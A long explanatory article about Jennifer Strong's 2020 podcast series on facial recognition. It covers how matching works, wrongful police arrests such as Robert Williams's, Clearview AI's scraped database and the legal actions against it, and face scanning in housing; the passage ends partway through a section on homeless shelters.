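# Jennifer Strong's podcast reporting on facial recognition, policing and surveillance

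## What did Jennifer Strong report on facial recognition, and how did she approach it?

Jennifer Strong is an audio journalist who hosted *In Machines We Trust*, a podcast about artificial intelligence from the magazine MIT Technology Review. Between August and December 2020, she and a small team made eight episodes about face recognition software, which compares images of faces to judge whether they show the same person. Half of the episodes cover police use of the software. The other half cover people who use it on police officers, and its use in housing, homeless shelters, sports arenas and shops. The episodes total just under three hours, and the magazine groups them on one page, MIT Technology Review's *In Machines We Trust*, as an "eight-part investigation". Strong often uses "face ID" to mean face recognition of every kind, not only the iPhone feature of that name.

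Strong came to facial recognition as a policy reporter. "I'm not a tech person," she told Dave Bittner in CyberWire's *We don't know what we need, until we do with facial recognition* (2020), an episode of the law and policy podcast *Caveat*. She had covered policy for public radio, where editors assigned her stories such as budgets, which may mean a lot to one listener and nothing to another. She later led long-form audio at The Wall Street Journal and created its podcast *The Future of Everything*, according to her staff biography, MIT Technology Review's *Jennifer Strong*. Her prizewinning Journal miniseries *Next Battlefield*, about AI, cybersecurity and warfare, is the closest to facial recognition of the earlier work listed there.

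Strong had wanted for a few years to make a show about AI for everybody. At a conference she met Gideon Lichfield, then Technology Review's editor-in-chief, and told him she wanted to make the "Planet Money" of AI, referring to the American public radio podcast that explains economics through stories. By her account, he said "OK, fine". She expected listeners to be harder to persuade because, in her experience, they tune out at the mention of AI, assuming it has nothing to do with them.

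### The eight episodes

The podcast opened with face recognition. MIT Technology Review released the four police episodes together on launch day, then the other four one at a time from mid-November.

| Date (2020) | Episode | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | When an Algorithm Gets It Wrong | The arrest of a man whom police falsely accused after using face recognition |
| 12 August | Land of a Billion Faces | Clearview AI, its database of faces and its chief executive |
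| 12 August | What Happens in Vegas… Is Captured on Camera | How police departments differ in their rules, with Las Vegas as a strict example |
| 12 August | Who Owns Your Face? | Police use against protesters, and what policy might look like |
| 18 November | When the Camera Turns on Police | Citizens who use the technology on police |
| 2 December | No Face... No Service | Housing projects, homeless shelters and schools |
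| 9 December | Your Face Could Be Your Ticket | Face mapping and tracking in sport, in the stands and on the court |
| 19 December | Attention Shoppers: You're Being Tracked | Cameras in stores that recognize faces and estimate age or mood |

Tate Ryan-Mosley and Emma Cillekens worked with Strong on all eight episodes. Karen Hao, the magazine's senior AI reporter, helped on the first three and shared the reporting and production from the fourth onwards. Anthony Green joined for the episodes on sport and shopping. Lichfield and Michael Reilly edited all eight. Between the two sets of four, the team also covered driverless cars, covid-19 research and software that supposedly reads emotions, among other subjects.

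MIT Technology Review repeated the Las Vegas episode in November 2020, the Clearview one in May 2021 and the sports one in December 2022. Its note to the sports repeat dates the original to 8 December, a day earlier than the feed does. Some titles also vary. For example, the magazine's page for "No Face... No Service" is headed "Facial recognition is quietly being used to control access to housing and social services".

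Strong returned to the subject at least once, in October 2021, when she and her colleagues released a 12-minute oral history with Joseph Atick. MIT Technology Review's *In Machines We Trust* (2021) credits him with helping to create the first commercially viable face recognition system. Atick had already been a guest on the shopping episode. An April 2023 episode on smart cities covered surveillance more broadly, with a researcher on Iran and a visit to Las Vegas. That August, Strong, Green and colleagues looked back on three seasons and 19 award nominations. Strong's next podcast, *SHIFT*, is about automation in daily life and has covered cybercrime, payments and AI in journalism, among other topics.

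### How face recognition works

The eight episodes cover several technologies that share one core operation. It is easiest to follow in a police search.

The search begins with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software must first find a face in the picture, and this step can fail. Strong told Bittner that the technology works well on a straight-on, well-lit image taken at face level, which a ceiling camera rarely provides. If the person is blinking, yawning or in profile, the software may not find a face.

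Once the software has a face, it turns it into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred. Stadium Tech Report, a trade publication, calls this list a "digital code". Modern systems use a neural network for this step. Developers train the network on many photographs until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people. The individual numbers don't necessarily represent anything a person would recognize, such as the distance between the eyes.

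The database already holds such a list for every face in it. The software compares the probe's list with each stored one, gives each pair a similarity score, and ranks the pairs by score. The people in the top-ranked pictures are the candidates. Some systems return only candidates above a set score, called a threshold. Others return the top 10 or 50 whatever their scores, so the operator gets a page of faces even when the person in the probe image is not in the database. A score measures how alike the two lists are, not the probability that the two pictures show the same person.

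A person is then supposed to compare the pictures and look for other evidence. In police work, a candidate should be only an investigative lead, which does not by itself justify an arrest. Several people explained this to Strong with the same comparison. If someone phones in to say that a neighbour did it, officers do not immediately go and handcuff the neighbour. Her first episode is about Robert Williams, a man from outside Detroit whom police arrested for a theft he had not committed.

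What varies from one use to another is how many faces the software compares, and whether the person knows.

A one-to-one check compares a face with one stored picture to confirm a claimed identity. Unlocking a phone is a familiar example, and Be Connected's *Who's watching you?*, a podcast from an Australian government programme, gives opening one's front door as another. The phone's owner chose to enrol, holds the camera straight and can type a code if the check fails.

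In a one-to-many search, like the police search above, the software compares an unknown face with the whole database to find out who it might be. Live face recognition does this continuously. Cameras scan the faces of people walking past, and the software compares each one with a watchlist and raises an alert when a score is high enough.

False matches become more likely as a system makes more comparisons. Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. A one-to-one check makes one comparison, so a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking someone's phone. A database search makes as many comparisons as there are faces in the database. If *f* is the false match rate and *N* the number of faces, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. That is about 1 percent for 10,000 faces, about 63 percent for a million, and close to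 certainty for ten million. The formula treats comparisons as independent, which real ones are not, since relatives and lookalikes resemble one another. Live scanning makes even more comparisons because it checks each passer-by against a whole watchlist. With 50,000 passers-by and a watchlist of 1,000, it would make 50 million comparisons and produce about 50 false alerts. Strong described to Bittner a system in Moscow with 100,000 cameras that reads a billion faces in a month. At that scale, even one false alert per million faces would mean a thousand false alerts a month.

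Some uses of facial recognition resemble one-to-one matching but can require a one-to-many search. Stadium Tech Report describes stadiums where fans who have enrolled beforehand go to a special lane and face a tablet, which recognizes them and approves all their tickets. Unless a fan first gives a name or shows a ticket, the software has to search for that face among everyone who has enrolled. This is a one-to-many search, though a small one among willing participants, even if it feels to the fan like unlocking a phone.

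Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union makes a different, partly overlapping distinction. In *Face Recognition Threatens to Replace Tickets, ID at Sports Events*, Stanley (2024) separates face recognition used by a person from face recognition used on a person. Face recognition lanes at stadiums are voluntary, but he still urges fans to avoid them because he fears they will make people used to showing their faces everywhere. Strong's series covers a similar range of uses, from fans who enrol for convenience to shoppers who are scanned without being asked.

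### People first, and no answers

CyberWire released the *Caveat* interview on 16 December 2020, three days before the shopping episode. Strong said in the interview that the second set of four was still in progress, so her remarks describe how she was working at the time and do not assess the finished series.

Strong approaches the subject by finding people it has affected. "If you make anything a people story, then it's an everybody story," she told Bittner. She said AI was not very hard to explain to the general public, or to her own father, once she stopped talking about AI and instead described how software helps decide whom police arrest, who gets bail or a mortgage, and whether a student seems to be cheating in an exam.

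The series features people affected by facial recognition mainly in its episodes on policing and housing, where the harm can be tied to specific people and events. The first episode includes Williams and his wife Melissa. "No Face... No Service" includes a community advocate, a lawyer from the Detroit Justice Center and the director of a community development corporation, along with the head of a company that sells identity systems. The sports episode draws mainly on technology executives and a football team's head of analytics, though it also includes a newspaper columnist. All four guests credited on the shopping episode come from the industry. Guest lists don't show everything an episode covers, and the shopping episode's description says bluntly that stores rarely ask permission. But shoppers who have been scanned are harder to find as witnesses, since they may never learn that it happened.

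Strong partly fills that gap with her own experience. She told Bittner that she had driven through toll booths with her children without knowing that they used face recognition, although she reported on it for a living. Her picture was in Clearview's database. She recalled stopping a tape of Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, to check that he had really talked about recognizing people by their ears. Ear recognition could help identify a passenger who passes the camera in profile.

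In these stories, Strong returns to her own concern about consent. Much of the technology "raises questions about consent", she said, "to me anyway". At the toll booth, for example, a driver cannot agree to a scan she does not know about, and if she does know, she may have no other road. Location complicates consent further. In London, where Strong walked with a source and discussed the city's trials of live face recognition, she found that crossing from public to private land could change what happens to the data from her face. Britain had a general data protection law, but in the United States, she said, nobody knew what would happen to the data.

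Strong's favourite comparison for AI regulation is with seatbelts. Cars had to exist before anyone knew they needed seatbelts, and she expects AI to go the same way. The comparison came up after Bittner had suggested a different model, the US Food and Drug Administration, and wondered whether social media platforms needed similar testing before release. A drug regulator tries to catch harm before the public is exposed, while with seatbelts the injuries come first. Ben Yelin, the lawyer who co-hosts *Caveat*, thought Strong's comparison was apt, and gloomy because people have to use the products before they know how much privacy they need.

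The seatbelt story is a fair description of how rules usually arrive, but it fits face recognition less well in two respects. Unlike drivers, who choose to get into a car, people on the pavement have not chosen to be filmed. People had also foreseen the danger. Strong recalled that Eric Schmidt of Google had predicted around 2011 that democracies would regulate the technology quickly, and nine years later people were still saying that somebody should. She said the delay arose because nobody had settled whose job it was to regulate, noting that the people who build algorithms are not judges.

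Strong is more guarded about solutions. She told Bittner that she was not offering answers or suggestions for the way forward and wanted people to have the conversation. She does not think that the technology's builders are malicious, but she doubts that "dreamers and techno-optimists" should also regulate themselves. She thinks that an arrest needs more behind it than a computer's result. She also agreed with researchers at Georgetown Law who suspected that companies ask for regulation mainly so that they can plan around it.

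The companies told Strong that society would decide. The creator of the Moscow system said it was up to people what kind of world they wanted to live in, and Clearview said much the same. Strong was less sure. "OK, well, is it really up to you and me? Maybe," she said to Bittner. The toll booths show the reason for her doubt, since people can hardly choose among uses of a technology they haven't noticed. She described her own job as letting them know it exists.

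## How do police use face recognition, and how did it lead to a wrongful arrest?

Police mostly use face recognition after a crime, to identify someone recorded on camera. *When an Algorithm Gets It Wrong* (Strong, Ryan-Mosley and Cillekens, 2020) describes how one such search led police to Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit suburbs.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The security camera recorded him in poor light, wearing a baseball cap and not looking at the lens. A contractor who worked on the shop's security sent the footage to the police. In March 2019, an examiner at the Michigan State Police searched a collection of 49 million photographs, using a still from the footage as the probe image. One of the candidates was an old driving licence photo of Williams.

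The state police sent Detroit a report with a warning in capital letters at the top that it was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest. Probable cause is the reasonable ground for suspicion that US law requires before police arrest someone. A detective put the licence photo in a line-up with five others and showed them to the security contractor, who picked Williams. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had seen only the footage, so her choice was another comparison of the same pictures. But the detective now had what looked like an eyewitness identification, and he obtained a warrant.

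Police arrested Williams on the afternoon of 9 January 2020, the date he and the producers give in National Geographic's *The battle for the soul of artificial intelligence*. Officers had first phoned him at work and told him to turn himself in, but he thought it was a crank call. Strong said on CyberWire's podcast that they were waiting when he got home, blocked him in on his driveway and arrested him in front of his children. He spent the night in jail before anyone told him why he had been arrested.

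The next day, detectives showed Williams a still from the shop and asked whether it was him. He held the picture beside his face and said no. One detective said the computer must have got it wrong, which was how Williams learned that software had been used to identify him. They still held him until the evening, about 30 hours in all. He had been driving home from work at the time of the theft, according to the website techyes. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks after the arrest and later apologized, and the police department acknowledged "sloppy investigative work".

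In *What happens when an algorithm gets it wrong?*, the summary on MIT Technology Review's series page, Strong and her team write that the odd thing was "that they told him about it", not that police used face recognition. Strong called the detective's disclosure more or less an accident. Without it, Williams would have known only that a witness had picked him out. He could have disputed her memory, but would have had no reason to ask about the probe image, the database or the other candidates.

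Later figures suggest she was right that defendants are rarely told about the use of face recognition. Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Fewer than 7 percent of the defendants were told that the police had used the software, according to Washington Post findings summarized in the AI Incident Database.

Hamid Khan, another guest on the first episode, belongs to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which campaigns against police surveillance in Los Angeles. In September 2020, a month after the episode, the Los Angeles Times reported that the city's police had used face recognition nearly 30,000 times since 2009, although the department had repeatedly denied using it. The coalition wants police to give up such tools altogether and opposes reforms that would let them continue under better rules.

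### Las Vegas, New York and the two Woodys

In *What Happens in Vegas… Is Captured on Camera*, Strong, Ryan-Mosley and Cillekens (2020) found few rules for how police search with face recognition. Strong told Bittner that police departments in towns big and small were coming to different conclusions, with no overarching policy. Some used Clearview AI, some refused to, and some built their own databases.

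Her team presents Las Vegas as having one of the tightest policies in the country, and Captain Dori Koren represents its police on the episode. The city's records give some idea of how such a policy works in practice. Todd Feathers, writing for Vice's technology site Motherboard in August 2020, reported that Las Vegas police ran 924 searches in 2019 and classed nearly half of the probe images as unsuitable. Suitable images produced a likely match about two-thirds of the time, and unsuitable ones only 18 percent of the time. Few departments could have supplied such figures, but the figures also show that officers ran hundreds of searches on images their own department considered poor.

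New York's police went further and changed the pictures. In 2017, a camera in a pharmacy recorded a man stealing beer, and a search with the blurry still found nobody. A detective thought the thief looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so officers searched with a photo of Harrelson from the internet instead. They picked a man from the list of candidates and eventually arrested him. (Strong told Bittner that the actor was Woody Allen, but her own episode's description has Harrelson.)

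Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law uncovered the case and published it in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019). She also found that New York officers edited photos before searching with them. They pasted a closed mouth from a stranger's photo over an open one, or mirrored half a face to replace the half the camera had missed. At least half a dozen other departments allowed searches with an artist's sketch.

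Such edits may help the software find a face, but part of that face is then invented. The software turns the pasted mouth into numbers along with everything else, so part of the resulting score describes a stranger, and with a celebrity photo the whole score does. A search with Harrelson's picture finds people who look like Harrelson, and the only link to the thief is one detective's opinion that the thief looks like him too. A detective's hunch can be a good start, but this one comes back as a computer result, and a witness or a judge may not know how it began.

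The guests on the Las Vegas episode are on both sides of this argument. Koren and Armando Aguilar, then an assistant chief in Miami, work for departments that use the technology. Albert Fox Cahn founded the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York group that campaigns for a ban on police use. Phil Mayor, a lawyer at the Michigan branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), represented Williams. He and his colleagues first asked Detroit to stop using face recognition in investigations, and later negotiated rules for its use.

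### Live cameras in London

Peter Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex and a guest on the first episode, had studied live face recognition on the street. London's Metropolitan Police held ten trials of the technology between 2016 and early 2019. Fussey and his colleague Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer, observed the last six from the control room and alongside the officers outside, and published their findings in July 2019.

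Across those six trials they could assess 42 matches. The officers watching the screens rejected 16 as not credible. Officers in the street tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. Fussey and Murray could therefore confirm only eight of the 42 matches, or 19 percent, as correct.

The police gave a very different error rate, about one in a thousand. They divided the false alerts by all the faces that had passed the cameras, nearly all of which rightly set off no alert. Both figures can be correct. The police figure measures how likely a passer-by is to set off a false alert. Fussey and Murray's figure is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop somebody, because the alert has already sounded by then.

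Fussey and Murray also noticed that officers tended to presume they should act on an alert, although human judgment was supposed to be the safeguard. They called for the trials to stop until the police had dealt with such problems. The study made news well beyond Britain, and the University of Essex counted more than 300 stories about it. Duan (2020) interviewed people in government, industry, civil society and the police, and argued in the same year as Strong's series that police forces should have to show both the public and experts that the technology works.

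London's police have since expanded their use of face recognition. In April 2026, the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's current practice was lawful and proportionate, according to a critical opinion piece in UnHerd (2026). After a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, the force announced in June that it would install more in the West End and Soho. A few months earlier, London Assembly member Garbett (2026) had urged Londoners in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* to tell the government that they did not want the cameras on their streets.

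### Where the errors come from

The Williams case involved three problems that people often treat as one: a bad picture, software that makes more mistakes with some groups than others, and police who treated a lead as proof.

Image quality is the simplest of them. A dark still of a man in a cap gives the software little to measure, and more accurate software cannot recover details the camera didn't record. In its lawsuit for Williams, the ACLU called the picture "woefully substandard".

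The evidence on unequal error rates was fairly new when Strong began. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial systems on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. The systems misjudged the sex of up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. They had to guess whether each face was male or female and never compared two faces, so the study did not test face recognition, although people still cite it as if it did.

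In December 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that evaluates such software, published a more direct test. It ran 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. In one-to-one checks, many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. In one-to-many searches, the kind detectives use, Black women had the highest rates of false matches. Some algorithms showed no such gap in searches, so the choice of product matters a good deal.

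NIST has continued testing, and the software has improved. By 2025, the best algorithms missed the right person in about one search in a thousand against a database of 12 million people. That test used police mugshots, though, which are well lit and taken straight on. False match rates in NIST's published tables still differ by age, sex and region of birth, and the differences are much larger for some products than for others.

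Large databases make all this worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons and the database holds one million people. A search then returns about ten wrong candidates. If the thief is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about eleven. If he isn't in it, all ten are innocent, and they may well look a lot like him. At the same rate, a search of 49 million photographs, the size of the collection in the Williams search, would return about 490 wrong candidates. If the database held a million people from a group with ten times the false match rate, a search would return about 100. A higher threshold shortens the list, but the wrong candidates left on it are the people who look most like the thief.

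James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, told a public meeting in June 2020 that the face recognition software, used by itself, would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time. He was defending the department, whose policy did not allow officers to rely on the software alone.

### Is a match only a lead?

Craig was giving the standard police reply that a match only tells officers where to look. On this view, Williams's arrest was a failure of detective work, and the remedy is better detectives. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* partly supports this, calling such errors "as much human as machine".

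*More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, a 2026 ACLU article by Yu and Wessler, names 14 people whom US police wrongfully arrested after a false face recognition match. In many of these cases, the police had good reason to doubt the match before they made the arrest.

| Person | Arrest | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, February 2019 | Police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results |
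| Michael Oliver | Detroit, July 2019 | He had full sleeves of tattoos, unlike the suspect |
| Kimberlee Williams | Oklahoma, on Maryland warrants, June 2021 | She had never been to Maryland |
| Randal Quran Reid | Georgia, on a Louisiana warrant, November 2022 | He had never been to Louisiana |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, February 2023 | She was eight months pregnant |
| Robert Dillon | Florida, August 2024 | He lived more than 300 miles from the crime |
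| Trevis Williams | New York, April 2025 | He was eight inches taller than the suspect and 70 pounds heavier |
| Angela Lipps | Tennessee, on a North Dakota warrant, July 2025 | She lived several states away |

Some of these officers did try to confirm the match, but they used steps that depended on it and so could do little to correct it. Yu and Wessler found that in at least seven cases police followed the search with a photo line-up. The software has already picked out someone who resembles the suspect, and the other photos show people who resemble him less, so a witness will naturally choose the lookalike. In other cases an officer simply compared the two pictures and agreed with the software.

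Dillon's case closely resembles Robert Williams's. Police accused Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, a city he says he had never visited. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) describes a low-quality probe image and a line-up shown to a witness who had not seen the crime, as in Williams's case in Detroit. According to ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), police did not tell the court that an employee had called the suspect a "regular" at the restaurant, or that licence plate readers had no record of Dillon's car nearby. Dillon pledged the title to his truck to post bond.

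An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search that named him. The sheriff, T.K. Waters, had earlier said that if an officer offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office" (quoted in Kiowa County Press, *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*). Yet his office also arrested a man from North Carolina after a false match, and that man spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, blames a lack of investigative rigour as well as the software.

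The warning can also get lost when someone outside the police runs the search, and a department's rules for its own searches do little about a name that comes from outside. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list sent back her name. The investigator told one Maryland county that the match came from face recognition software, but two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. She spent six months in jail. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that the match that led Reno police to arrest Jason Killinger came from the Peppermill casino.

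Police are supposed to treat a face recognition match as only a lead, but that rule poorly describes what they do. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail in 2024 over a bad cheque, though he was not at the bank when someone presented it. In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Meredith treated the issue as a constitutional one, writing that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Vizcay Osorio notes in the lawsuit that the detective's own department allowed face recognition only for leads. The ruling does not decide whether the detective is liable.

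### Detroit's rules and the count so far

In September 2019, before Detroit police arrested Williams, the city's police board limited face recognition to violent crimes and home invasions. That would have ruled out a search over stolen watches, but the search in Williams's case had been run six months earlier, and nobody went back to check the warrant. The limit did not protect Woodruff either, because police suspected her of carjacking, a violent crime.

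The June 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit dealt with the line-up instead. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based on a face recognition lead and a line-up without independent evidence. The department also agreed to train its officers and to review every case since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to get a warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Mayor said he hoped it would be a model for other departments that insist on using the technology. Yu and Wessler's list includes three arrests in Detroit, but none after February 2023. That is encouraging, though the numbers are too small to prove that the rules work.

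In 2024, the ACLU knew of seven wrongful arrests nationwide involving face recognition, and by June 2026 it knew of 15. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the total at over a dozen that month. Osorio's case would bring the ACLU's count to at least 16, since its June list does not include Kentucky. The Federation of American Scientists, which counts more strictly, had only nine documented cases in March 2026. Most people on the ACLU's list are Black, but several of the more recent cases, including Kimberlee Williams's, involve white people.

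The count of 15 or 16 wrongful arrests includes only people who found out that face recognition was involved. Kimberlee Williams went to jail in 2021, and her case was added about five years later. Police could fairly say that the count is small compared with the 186 arrests that followed searches in Miami alone.

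## Whose faces are in the databases, and did they consent?

Michigan's police searched for a watch thief in a collection that included driving licence photos taken by the state. Clearview AI, a New York company, copied its pictures from the internet instead. In *Land of a Billion Faces*, Strong, Ryan-Mosley and Cillekens (2020) call its database one of the most comprehensive collections of faces in the world. Strong's picture was in it, and they warn listeners that theirs probably are too.

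### How Clearview built its database

Clearview gathered the pictures by scraping, which means using software to open web pages one after another and save the pictures along with each page's address. One early source was the payment service Venmo, whose website displayed recent payments with the users' profile pictures. Clearview's co-founder, Hoan Ton-That, had a program reload the page repeatedly and save the faces it showed. Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who exposed the company, said in Technically Optimistic's *Transcript S2 Episode 5* that he collected more than a million faces this way. She told an audience at the University of Virginia School of Law that Clearview had 3 billion faces by the autumn of 2019, when she first heard of it. Many came from Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube.

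Clearview stores each face with the address of the page it came from. An officer who uploads a probe image gets back similar faces, with links to those pages, according to Fortune (2020). A link may lead to a profile that gives the person's name, employer and friends.

A mugshot database holds only people whom police have arrested, and a match leads to an arrest record. Clearview's database can include anyone whose face appears on a public page, such as children, people who have never opened a social media account and people in the background of somebody else's holiday photo. It may also hold dozens of pictures of one person at different ages and angles, which helps when the probe image is poor. But searching more faces produces more false matches, so Clearview needs a far stricter threshold than a county sheriff with a small collection.

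An early case in Indiana shows why detectives wanted Clearview. Hill reported in The New York Times in January 2020 that a bystander had filmed one man shooting another after a fight in a park. The gunman had no driving licence and no arrests as an adult, so police could not identify him from government databases. State police used Clearview to find him in a video that someone had posted on social media with his name in the caption, and solved the case within 20 minutes.

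### Clearview's defence

Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, told Strong that the future would be full of face recognition whether or not anyone regulated it. The episode's other guest is Alexa Daniels-Shpall of the Police Executive Research Forum, a Washington organization that advises police chiefs on policy. Strong told CyberWire that the departments that refused to use Clearview objected to its searching social media pictures "that we don't keep private".

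Ton-That had already defended the company on American television that February, in PBS's *Clearview AI CEO Defends Facial Recognition Software* (2020). Clearview's argument has stayed much the same since. The company says it collects only public pictures, as Google does, and that police use its software after a crime to identify a suspect or a victim, not to watch people in the street. It also says the software solves cases, including child abuse cases in which investigators have a picture of the victim but no name.

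The last of these points is the strongest, and the Indiana shooting supports it. The comparison with Google is weaker, because someone who types a name into a search engine already knows whom they are looking for, whereas Clearview's customers start with a stranger's face and end with a name. People who post wedding photos accept that strangers may see them, but they have hardly agreed to appear in a police search ten years later, and the guests in the background have agreed to neither. Hill told the journalist Sullivan, in *Why weren't we prepared for a superpower like this being unleashed?*, that the companies scraped the photos "without anyone's consent". Making an account private later does not remove the photos already copied.

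Nor did Clearview deal only with the police. Its clients had included Walmart and the National Basketball Association, Fortune found in March 2020.

Robert Williams never agreed to a search of his licence photo either, as Clearview could point out, and most police databases can't really be described as consensual. But a driver at least knows that the state has the photo, and voters can ask their legislators to restrict its use. Terry Gross, introducing Hill in Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, told listeners that their faces were most likely already in a database that strangers could search without their knowledge.

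### Clearview since 2020

The database has grown about twentyfold since Strong's episode. Ton-That said it held 10 billion photos in WIRED's *Clearview AI Has New Tools to Identify You in Photos*, in October 2021. Hill later put it at 40 billion, and by 2025 the company was advertising more than 60 billion. The tools Ton-That described to WIRED would sharpen blurred pictures and fill in the part of a face behind a mask. They raise the same problem as the New York detectives' pasted mouths, because the software has to guess at details missing from the photo.

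Ton-That stepped down as chief executive in December 2024. Richard Schwartz, his co-founder, and Hal Lambert, an early investor and Republican fundraiser, took over jointly. Ton-That resigned as president two months later but stayed on the board. The US government has remained an important customer. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a contract worth $3.75 million in September 2025, partly to identify people who assault its officers. In February 2026, Customs and Border Protection agreed to pay $225,000 for a year's access.

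American courts have restricted Clearview's customers more than its scraping. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between the data company hiQ Labs and LinkedIn that scraping public pages probably did not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking. Technically Optimistic rightly called the ruling narrow, because it concerned hacking and did not address whether a company may turn a scraped photo into a face scan.

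Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face. The ACLU sued Clearview under the act in 2020, and the EFF, a digital rights group, filed a supporting brief. In the settlement of May 2022, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private businesses and individuals nationwide. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

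In a separate class action, Clearview did not have the money to pay everyone whose face it had scanned, so it offered them a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. A federal judge approved the deal in March 2025 over the objections of more than 20 state attorneys general. The people in the database will get more money if Clearview does well, and the deal does not require the company to stop scraping.

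European regulators treated the scraping itself as unlawful, and several ordered Clearview to delete their residents' data.

| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million more in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

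The British fine was the regulator's third largest, according to Sydney Business Insights, a University of Sydney podcast. A tribunal overturned it in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police forces, which it considered outside the regulator's reach. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 and sent the case back. Clearview argues that European law does not apply to a company with no business there, and regulators have had little success making it pay. The Dutch authority said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

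### A face as a house key

Most people in Clearview's database do not know they are in it. Tenants do know when their landlord installs a face scanner at the front door, but they can't easily refuse to use it because they need to get home. In *No Face... No Service*, Strong, Ryan-Mosley and colleagues (2020) look at facial recognition in housing projects, homeless shelters, schools and whole cities. Some of the people they meet see the technology as a way to bring vulnerable people to social services, and others see it as an invasion of privacy and dignity.

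In 2013, Knickerbocker Village, an affordable housing complex in Manhattan, installed a system that recognizes faces and movement. The complex has 12 buildings, 1,600 flats and about 4,000 residents, according to the Social Science Research Council. McElroy, a researcher who studies what tenants' groups call "landlord tech", lists it among several large complexes, mostly in non-white neighbourhoods, where landlords installed such systems without the tenants' consent. Affordable flats in Manhattan are scarce, so a resident who dislikes the scanner can't easily move.

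Fabian Rogers, a guest on the episode, lived at Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, where the landlord, Nelson Management Group, wanted to control entry with a face recognition system called StoneLock. Coda Story reported that the company argued the system would make tenants safer and called their complaints "baseless". One tenant feared that the landlord would share her face with the police. Others thought the cameras would catch people in petty breaches of their leases, which the landlord could use to evict them and raise the rent. Rogers and his neighbours organized, and the landlord dropped the plan in 2019. Rogers was working with the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project by the time he spoke to Strong's team. The team also interviewed Eric Williams, a senior staff attorney at the Detroit Justice Center.

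Keys get lost, copied and lent, and residents of a building with a broken lock have good reason to want something better. But a key fob can also keep strangers out, and it reveals less about the person carrying it than a face scan does. Fast Company's *In Texas, facial recognition is becoming a way of life* (2022) describes a New York City Council proposal that would have made landlords offer tenants physical keys, so that tenants could refuse the scanner and still live there.

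Landlords have also begun to scan the faces of prospective tenants. The Markup's *Touring a Rental?* (2024) describes how some companies that rent out homes, many of which are single-family houses, ask for a "selfie check" before an unaccompanied viewing. A person worn out by months of searching will probably take the selfie. Some renters had already lost a home because of face recognition errors during tenant screening.

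In July 2025, five years after Strong's episode, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on technology in rental housing. It found that face recognition could improve safety but could also make more mistakes with some groups than with others and let owners monitor renters without their consent. GAO staff interviewed officials at ten public housing agencies, and all ten said that agencies needed more direction. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had given them only general advice, with nothing specific on managing privacy risks or sharing data with the police. GAO recommended that the department provide specific guidance on both.

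### Beds and meals

Homeless shelters have a better reason than most landlords to identify people. Staff want to keep out anyone who has attacked another resident and connect newcomers with the right medical or housing help. In OrgCode's *Should Facial Recognition Be Used in Homeless Service Delivery?*, a shelter provider points out that people without identification can't open most bank accounts or use many social services. People who sleep rough often lose their documents, but a face can't be lost or stolen in the same way.

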